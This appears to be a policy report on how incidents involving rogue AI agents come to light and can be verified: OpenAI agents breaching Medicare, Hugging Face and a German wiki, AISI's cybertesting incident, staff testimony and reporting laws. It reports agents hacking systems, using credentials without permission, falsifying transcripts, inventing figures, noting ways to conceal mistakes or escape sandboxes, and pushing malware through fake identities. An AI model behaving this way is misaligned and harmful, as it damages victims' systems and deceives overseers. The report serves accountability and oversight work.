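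Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, and that investigators did not believe it had reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Investigators were also checking other government systems, three of which the agent might have compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). OpenAI apologised within a week and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but the company's later cooperation constructive.

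OpenAI also told the public less than it had told the victim. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), which dates the breach to 18 June, noted that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate this and mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Yet OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, said the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. The file may have been harmless, but creating it showed that the agent could write to a government machine as well as read from it.

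Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI has since invited in for a pilot assessment, searches the public internet for signs of agents. On 23 September it reported early rogue activity and attempted hacking it had found through urlquery.net, a service that opens a web address for a visitor and publishes a report on the result. A week later it reported that agents had targeted US and Canadian government websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, an index of this work, describes agents that "appear to have used aggressive techniques" to get data that was already public. The summary names no model or operator, so there is no particular lab to answer it.

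### What OpenAI has disclosed itself

The wiki story pushed OpenAI into publishing more. On 17 September, 13 days after Reuters' report, it released a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, together with six cases. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases to publish. Fortune reported that it had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

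Outsiders could hardly have found some of these cases, which may have left no trace outside the company. A version of OpenAI's Astra model in training left itself notes 27 times saying that it need not be subservient, and GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes. Other cases involved outside systems. One model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for a California county's earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not find them.

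The table compares how the main incidents came to light (a dash means no known response).

| Incident | First to notice | First to tell the public | Surfaced from | Lab's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Outside | OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July |
| DseWiki, May to July | The moderator, 2 June | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Outside | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
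| Ten or more other message-board sites | Volunteers | Volunteers and the press, September | Outside | OpenAI did not at first explain how or why agents used them |
| US and Canadian government websites | Transluce | Transluce, 30 September | Outside | — |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Inside | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September and later apologised |
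| OpenAI's 19 published cases | OpenAI | OpenAI, from 17 September | Inside | Published under its voluntary framework |
| Anthropic's four hacking-test incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic, from 30 July | Inside | Anthropic agreed to a review by METR |

The rows may overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, one of OpenAI's first six cases concerns agents that passed files to one another through public websites, which is similar to what the volunteers found.

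The victims' ignorance matters more than the totals. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and neither had the two organisations that Anthropic reached. A lack of complaints from victims is therefore weak support for a lab's denial. Hugging Face caught its intruders partly because it is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring.

### From a trace to an operator

An investigator has to show that an AI agent left a trace before linking it to a lab. On DseWiki, the users called themselves and one another agents, worked faster than people can, and concentrated on the kind of technical question that labs use in tests. The site also had almost no human visitors to confuse them with.

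The researchers also said that public server logs showed much of the activity coming from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers. Microsoft could probably match an IP address and time to a specific customer, but a volunteer cannot force it to.

The investigator then needs evidence of who ran the agents. About half the users on DseWiki had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names are weak evidence because an agent or a prankster can choose any name. The researchers also saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the activity, and few other people had a reason to look at a dormant German wiki. However, OpenAI employees might have made the same visits if they were investigating someone else's agents. The case was still strong because one hoaxer could not easily have produced all the clues, including the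 visits by OpenAI staff.

Identifying the model is harder, and its developer may not be the one operating it. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, agents turned a public GitHub repository into a message board. Most of them ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but the Institute was operating them. If an outsider had recognised the model and asked Anthropic whether it had run those agents, Anthropic could truthfully have said no.

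The final step is to search the operator's transcripts for the command that left the trace, as METR's team did for the message board. The outsider can help confirm the match by withholding some details. For example, if the hosting firm gives Larkfield the day of the login but not the minute, and Larkfield replies with the right minute, it has almost certainly found the right run. But a lab can also use secrecy as a reason not to answer, as OpenAI did when the researchers refused to share their report.

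Transluce often cannot tell from network records which model or operator was behind an agent's activity. When an agent loads a page through urlquery.net, the request reaches the website from the service's machines, and a public scan report shows what was requested but not necessarily who requested it. The agent's task may not identify the operator either. In one case that Transluce lists with "Model and operator unknown", agents used public web services to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, and one of them split its code across 42 web addresses. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of expert knowledge that any lab, university or hobbyist might run. Transluce did name models in a case involving public benchmark runs, where MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get round a government website's bot checks, but it did not establish that any of them had succeeded.

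### How far outside evidence goes

Outside records often date events better than a lab's own. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, while Hugging Face could tell to the minute when the first and last actions it recovered took place. Dates of activity don't show what the lab knew, though. Willison presumed that activity on the wiki stopped on 22 June because OpenAI had shut the agents down. If he is right, someone at OpenAI may have known about them in June, but the test could also simply have ended.

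Anyone can check public evidence. Von Arx and her colleagues published the data they had collected, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours. But outsiders can't use it to explain why the agents behaved as they did. Willison asked how so many agents had settled on the same obscure wiki and suggested that training might have taught the model where to look, but only OpenAI could test that idea. The posts are some evidence of intent, since agents told one another what they were trying to do and how to hide it. However, an agent's posts may not match its reasoning, and the private reasoning that METR could quote from OpenAI's transcripts never appeared on the wiki.

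Counts are uncertain as well. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits and SiliconANGLE about 17,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. One agent can use several names, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. Outsiders also don't know in how many similar runs the agents behaved well, so they cannot say whether the behaviour was common. A search of old wikis, like a keyword search of transcripts, finds only what people expect. It finds message boards but misses an agent that quietly reads a company's files.

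### When an outside report should start a formal check

Outsiders will seldom be able to prove which lab was responsible. If labs were questioned only once there was proof, those whose agents left the fewest clues would be questioned least. Making a lab search its records should therefore require much less evidence than accusing it in public. Searching for particular times and phrases is a small job for a company that has already reviewed billions of runs.

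A report should trigger a formal check if its authors have preserved the trace for others to examine, an AI agent is the most likely source, and the agent entered, altered or disrupted someone's system without permission, or tried to. The report should also contain at least two clues to who operated the agent that one hoaxer could not easily have faked. If those clues are missing, an official body could put the same question to every lab that might plausibly have run the agent. The report should not have to name the model, prove intent or show lasting harm, because the check is meant to establish those things.

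The wiki report met these conditions on the day it came out. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July met all but one, since the company had a log and knew an agent had broken in, but did not know whose agent it was. A question to every lab running hacking tests that week could have reached OpenAI three days before it noticed the problem. Transluce's findings on government websites would justify a similar question to several labs. Its October report of agents searching five archives of old newspapers would justify one only if the agents had forced their way in.

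A formal check should also follow when a lab's public statement omits something in the victim's records, or when a lab does not answer. The Medicare case would have qualified on 24 September, because Albanese mentioned written files and OpenAI's published account did not.

Someone could abuse such a rule by staging a fake message board to embarrass a rival lab. The lab would then have to search its transcripts, but if a verifier confirmed that no run matched, this would clear the lab more convincingly than its own denial.

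## What government AI institutes can confirm

An official body that questions labs about a stray AI agent needs staff who can judge the answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already have such staff. Both test frontier models, often before release and sometimes with the safety filters off. Neither is responsible for checking a lab's account of an incident, though AISI has had to write an incident account of its own.

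### What the agreements cover

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states its aim as keeping progress in AI from catching Britain or the world off guard. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists its core functions, which include safety research and testing models before and after deployment. AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and labs give it their models voluntarily.

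CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the US Commerce Department. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated and continue, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

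The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, exchange information with the labs and run tests in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the labs had still not released.

No published term deals with incidents. NIST's announcement does not mention them, but it describes the agreements without reproducing their text, so an unpublished clause could cover them. The terms "information-sharing" and "post-deployment assessment" are broad enough for a willing lab to bring CAISI in after a break-in, though an unwilling lab could reply that it had not promised to do so. Britain's AISI describes its agreement with Google DeepMind as a research memorandum, and its partnership with Microsoft as covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's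 resilience to AI.

### Testing a model and investigating an event

Pre-release testers find out what a model can do under conditions they choose. An incident investigator has to start from records and work out what the model did, under conditions that developers and testers may not have planned for.

In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result shows that the model could break into a poorly defended company. If Anthropic had claimed that the model had never done so, AISI could not have used this result to check the claim, because it had tested a copy of the model and had not searched Anthropic's transcripts.

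An institute may also be unable to confirm a claim within its own expertise. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that got round OpenAI's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Labs also commonly claim to have fixed the problem after a safety incident.

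Testing is more useful for checking a lab's claims about the cause of an incident. AISI can run a model repeatedly with its filters off, which most researchers cannot. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. If OpenAI later called such an attack a freak event, that result would be evidence against the claim. AISI has also tested frontier labs' internal monitors for weaknesses, and that experience would help it assess a lab's claim that its monitors found nothing.

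With Larkfield's consent, AISI could test the same model on a mock server and measure how often it used a stranger's password. AISI would still need Larkfield's own records to confirm that the agent had entered only one real server.

### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its own test machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI was running a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' filters off and internet access deliberately allowed, to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

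They found 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread over ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but with so few runs, their true rate could be as high as about 7%, even if it was the same for all five.

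AISI published its account and a technical report on 4 August, seven days after it noticed the problem. OpenAI had taken 38 days from detection to publish a technical report, though its incident was much larger. AISI also admitted that it had no live monitoring built for the test, that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

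People outside AISI could confirm the worst part of the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that GitHub, where it happened, agreed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI had not named the project, but SC Media identified it as myNetwork and named a witness, Sinan Can Demir, who had warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent had then tried to discredit him from a second account. Demir could vouch for what happened on one page of one project, but the total of 19 actions and the finding of no real-world harm still rested on AISI's own search.

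AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. As of 25 November, AISI's list of its own work did not include the review, though METR may have begun it or published it elsewhere.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, analysed the nine Mythos 5 runs that AISI had flagged. AISI released its own follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the same day. Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Their agreement carries weight because they had opposite interests, since AISI would look better if the fault lay in the model and Anthropic if it lay in the test. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were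 being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Because Anthropic analysed only the runs that AISI had flagged, its analysis could not show whether AISI had missed any.

*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two complaints from critics of AISI. Some thought it obvious, after the Hugging Face attack, that the agents should not have had open internet access. Others objected to calling a model "rogue" for hacking when its task was to hack. AISI had released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done for their incidents, so readers could partly judge the second complaint for themselves. Experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues weaken that complaint, because Mythos 5 frequently attacked in simulations even where, if asked directly, it answered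 that doing so would harm real people.

AISI could answer quickly because it had run the tests and held all the transcripts. A government institute checking an incident at a lab would not have the transcripts at the start.

### Limits on access and publication

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations in private. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's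 AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

Some of CAISI's work still came out during the pause. Around late July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models. This does not show whether CAISI could publish an embarrassing result about an American lab.

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework for labs to give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. The administration completed the framework by 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was expected to cover confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure. The White House declined to comment, so it gave no public reason for the secrecy. The order also classifies the tests of hacking ability,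 which is easier to defend because an adversary could learn from the details which abilities the government fears most.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the rules of the White House review process. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and favour the largest labs over open-source companies that could not see the rules. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires a lab to report anything after an incident.

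AISI has more freedom to publish, but labs can release models without giving it access first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. The British government did not complain publicly, and said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the week before, ahead of its release.

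The decision came four weeks after AISI published its report on Mythos 5, but no public evidence connects the two. AISI had also paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause might have made it difficult to test Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not given it as a reason, and it did not prevent the test of GPT-6 Astra. The exclusion may have been brief, since AISI's December study of monitoring included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series.

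Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the September decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on labs to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. His argument is stronger after an incident. A lab usually wants a government test before a launch because a good result helps it sell the model, but it has much less to gain from an inquiry into a break-in.

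### The December cryptography confirmation

The quickest official confirmation of a lab's finding in 2026 concerned mathematics. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed it the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

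Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, quotes their assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

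The confirmation clarified what the NSA had warned about. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption, and the NSA had not made clear whether its warning was about that attack. Whitehouse said it was not. After 3 December the public could reasonably believe that somebody had found a real weakness in algorithms now in use, and that two governments took it seriously.

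People outside the classified channels could not judge how serious the problem was. They also could not tell whether the NCSC had checked the mathematics itself or accepted the NSA's word, in which case the two statements amounted to one check. The two labs might have found the same weakness, which would be useful corroboration, or two different ones. The NCSC spoke one day after the NSA's public warning, but that speed is hard to interpret because it is not public how long the Americans had already spent on the work.

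The assurance that there was no immediate threat was even harder to test. *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) describes American government messages that appear to conflict, with the agencies playing down the danger while the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Both positions can be right, because a spy who records encrypted traffic today may be able to read it years later, which gives those networks reason to hurry even if nobody can yet exploit the weakness. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office shared the NSA's assessment. The NCSC had its own interest in the news, because it wanted organisations to stop treating its deadlines for the switch as optional.

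This confirmed a discovery, not a lab's account of an incident. An expert can check a flaw in an algorithm from the written argument, without knowing which model found it or what else the model did. To confirm an incident, a verifier has to establish what happened on particular machines. If one of the labs had also said that its model never tried the attack on a real system and that nobody outside the company had seen the method, both statements could be false even if the flaw was real. Whitehouse did not address claims like these. Even the claim that the discoveries came from tests of unreleased models rests on the labs' word.

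### Governments as verifiers

Government staff can hold security clearances, so a lab may be able to show them evidence it cannot safely publish. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can draw on national-security information that others lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly praised governments' expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence. A lab that worries about a rival learning its methods also has less to fear from a civil servant than from an evaluator who will soon work for a competitor.

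Public institutes also keep operating between incidents. METR had to agree terms and assemble a team after the Hugging Face attack, whereas AISI already had researchers, equipment and years of earlier results for comparison. AISI takes no fee from the labs it tests, and its report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that it will publish unwelcome findings about a company whose cooperation it needs.

A government that takes no fees from AI labs can still have a stake in what an investigation finds. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", but the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. An agency that relies on a model may prefer that its incidents look minor, while officials in a dispute with its developer may prefer that they look serious. CAISI is also the industry's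 main point of contact in the US government, and its agreements are partly meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. Those roles are legitimate, but they are in tension with telling the public that an American lab has misled it.

Even when a cleared official knows that a lab's statement is false, secrecy rules may forbid them to say why, or to say anything. The public then has to trust the official instead of the lab. AISI's handling of its own incident was more persuasive than the cryptography confirmation because outsiders could check parts of it against GitHub, a named witness and some of the prompts.

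CAISI is well placed to get access to American labs, but in June it reportedly lost control over when it could publish. AISI publishes a great deal but has no guaranteed access to labs. Neither limit is due to a lack of technical skill. An agreement signed before an incident could address both by giving the institute the right to see the records and state its conclusion publicly. The power to compel a lab belongs to regulators and legislatures.

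### Institutes in other countries

Most comparable bodies have less access than AISI. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, by which time Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. Foreign institutes' access also depends on US export policy. In June the US government cut off foreign users by temporarily restricting exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its more widely available counterpart. A similar order during an inquiry could stop a foreign investigator from rerunning a model.

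Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May to work with AISI on evaluation methods and share research findings. The agreement would not have entitled either institute to see OpenAI's transcripts when an agent broke into the Medicare portal the following month. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings such institutes together, met in Seoul to discuss good practice in testing. None of these arrangements, as AISI describes them, includes investigating an incident.

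The network could still help verify claims about what caused an incident. If AISI reproduced an attack in a simulation, a second institute with access to the model could repeat the experiment and publish its own result. A classified briefing from AISI would be quicker, but the second government would be relying on AISI's work.

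## Staff testimony, reporting laws and subpoenas

AISI and CAISI cannot make a lab open its records, but an official with a subpoena can. A lab's own staff often already know what the records contain. Subpoenas and staff testimony both depend on law, because officials need the power to demand answers and employees who speak need protection from dismissal.

### What staff know that records don't show

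Suppose an engineer at Larkfield knows three things. A monitor flagged the firewall on Friday, but a manager let the test run anyway. The lab claimed that no other model had done anything similar, but its search skipped one group of machines because their logs were in an older format. Another agent escaped in the spring, and a colleague closed the gap without filing a report. A ten-minute interview with the engineer would reveal all three facts, which a verifier could not learn even by reading every transcript from the weekend.

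In the Hugging Face case, records show that OpenAI's test continued after the alert of 27 June, but they don't show what the on-call staff who advised against stopping it believed the agents were doing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the promises OpenAI made when it restructured, quotes an OpenAI employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". An investigator would want to ask the employee what those incidents were, when they happened and who else knew. The campaign also points out that nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes before July.

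Staff could also settle a dispute about the German wiki. The researchers who found the agents' posts saw the activity stop abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), they inferred that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on timing alone, and anyone on the team that ran the test could confirm or correct it.

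Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee made the requests.

Employees can be wrong. They see only part of the company, repeat what colleagues told them, and may have a grievance or a friend to protect. Their testimony is most useful when it leads to a record. If the Larkfield engineer names the machines that the search skipped, the verifier can ask for logs from those machines, and the finding no longer depends on the engineer's word.

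### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company describing a "breach of trust" and denying that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation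 group. OpenAI did not publish the details.

The three give different reasons for their dismissals, and only Korbak's mentions METR by name. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies doing so. Wang says her dismissal was about access to an executive's email.

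Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that the company was still developing its internal policies during it. They say that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood, and that METR's trust depended on close communication. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that senior people knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information.

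The accounts conflict most directly over whether clear rules existed in August. Comparing a dated copy of the policy with Korbak's messages to METR would do much to settle this, but neither is public. METR has its side of the correspondence and declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file. Without the policy and the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished cooperation with a verifier or a real breach of confidence.

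In their first interview after the dismissals, Balesni and Korbak said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as a warning against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their incidents. That goes too far, since Hugging Face, volunteers and an Australian prime minister all disclosed incidents involving OpenAI's agents before the company did, but it is close to true for anything that leaves no trace outside the lab.

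METR's team had to request its data through people like Korbak, and its report improved because OpenAI kept finding more. Whoever is right about the dismissal, an employee in the same job now knows that his predecessor was dismissed within about five weeks of publication, and has good reason to ask a lawyer before answering each question in the next inquiry. The three say that their former colleagues are already afraid. They asked OpenAI to set out plainly how staff may work with outside groups, and a research leader there wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

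### OpenAI's rules for talking to assessors

The rules OpenAI introduced in November are clearer. OpenAI's terms for the four groups of embedded assessors include a protocol on employee discussions, and Apollo Research has described how it applies to its own pilot. Apollo's staff may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reported.

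Apollo also cannot use information from a conversation with an employee in what it publishes unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes these terms and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the pilots unacceptable.

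A company can reasonably want a check on informal remarks, because an engineer may misremember a date or describe another team's system, and publishing the error would be unfair to the lab. But the check is a problem when the employee contradicts the lab's public account. If Larkfield's engineer tells an assessor that a manager saw the alert on Friday, the assessor would have to ask Larkfield to confirm that its own statement was incomplete. The assessor could instead look for independent proof, such as a chat message from that Friday. But without access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the assessors may know that the proof exists and have no way to get it.

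The right to disclose a refusal helps less than it seems to. If the lab approved only six people for interviews and the assessor publicly noted that it had declined to attest to a statement about Friday's alert, managers could work out who had talked. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that these conversations matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

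METR's July proposal called for staff interviews, and its team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in August. Anthropic's September agreement with METR looks more generous because it permits employees to share confidential information. Witnesses need privacy as well as permission, so interviews about who knew what should take place without a manager or company lawyer present, and the lab should not learn which employee said what.

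### Whom an employee may safely tell

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only those employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

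That list does not include METR, journalists or the victim. The Larkfield engineer could lawfully report Friday's alert to the attorney general if the report met one of the two conditions, but a break-in at a small hosting firm might not count as a catastrophic risk. The other condition looks easier to meet, because SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. An engineer who maintained the company's servers and had no responsibility for safety risks might not be covered.

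Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, promises protection from retaliation to staff who raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI says employees may report to government agencies, including the California attorney general, and has run an anonymous phone line since April 2024. Its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. That may work for an ordinary complaint, but a report that the company misled the public about an incident would go to people who might have approved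 the misleading statement.

### What labs must report, and when

Reporting laws give officials information without anyone having to risk their job. The table lists the main duties of frontier model developers (a dash means unknown).

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident; three of the four kinds require harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
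| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws | — | — | — |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

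The European deadlines differ slightly from those for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the Act treats general-purpose models separately. Labs that sign the code of practice accept its timetable to show that they comply with the Act.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so it matters who knew and when. OpenAI confirmed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 August. But if OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident when its monitoring tool raised the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face. A log can show when the alert was raised, but the staff who read it would have to say whether they understood it well enough to have "discovered" an incident.

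The law may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would have had to fit California's fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer. The agents did falsify parts of their transcripts, but METR's team found only weak signs that they meant to deceive people, and a company lawyer could rely heavily on that finding to argue that the category didn't apply.

A report to the regulator is another claim about the incident. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Larkfield could meet those requirements by copying its press statement. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the transcripts or inspect the test machines. The office can also receive reports from the public, so the hosting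 firm could send its own account, and a careful official might notice a discrepancy between the two.

A legally required report has one advantage over a press release, because a lab can be penalized if the report is false. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report, and New York's fines reach the same amount for a first violation. These sums are small for a frontier lab, but enforcement cases could bring internal documents into court.

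SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. In principle this would cover careless testing, but the company writes the framework. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI drew up a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The older *Preparedness Framework* applies to models OpenAI uses internally, but the new one applies largely to models it has deployed externally. A breach involving an internal-only prototype may therefore fall outside the document the state can enforce.

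### Who has the power to test a report

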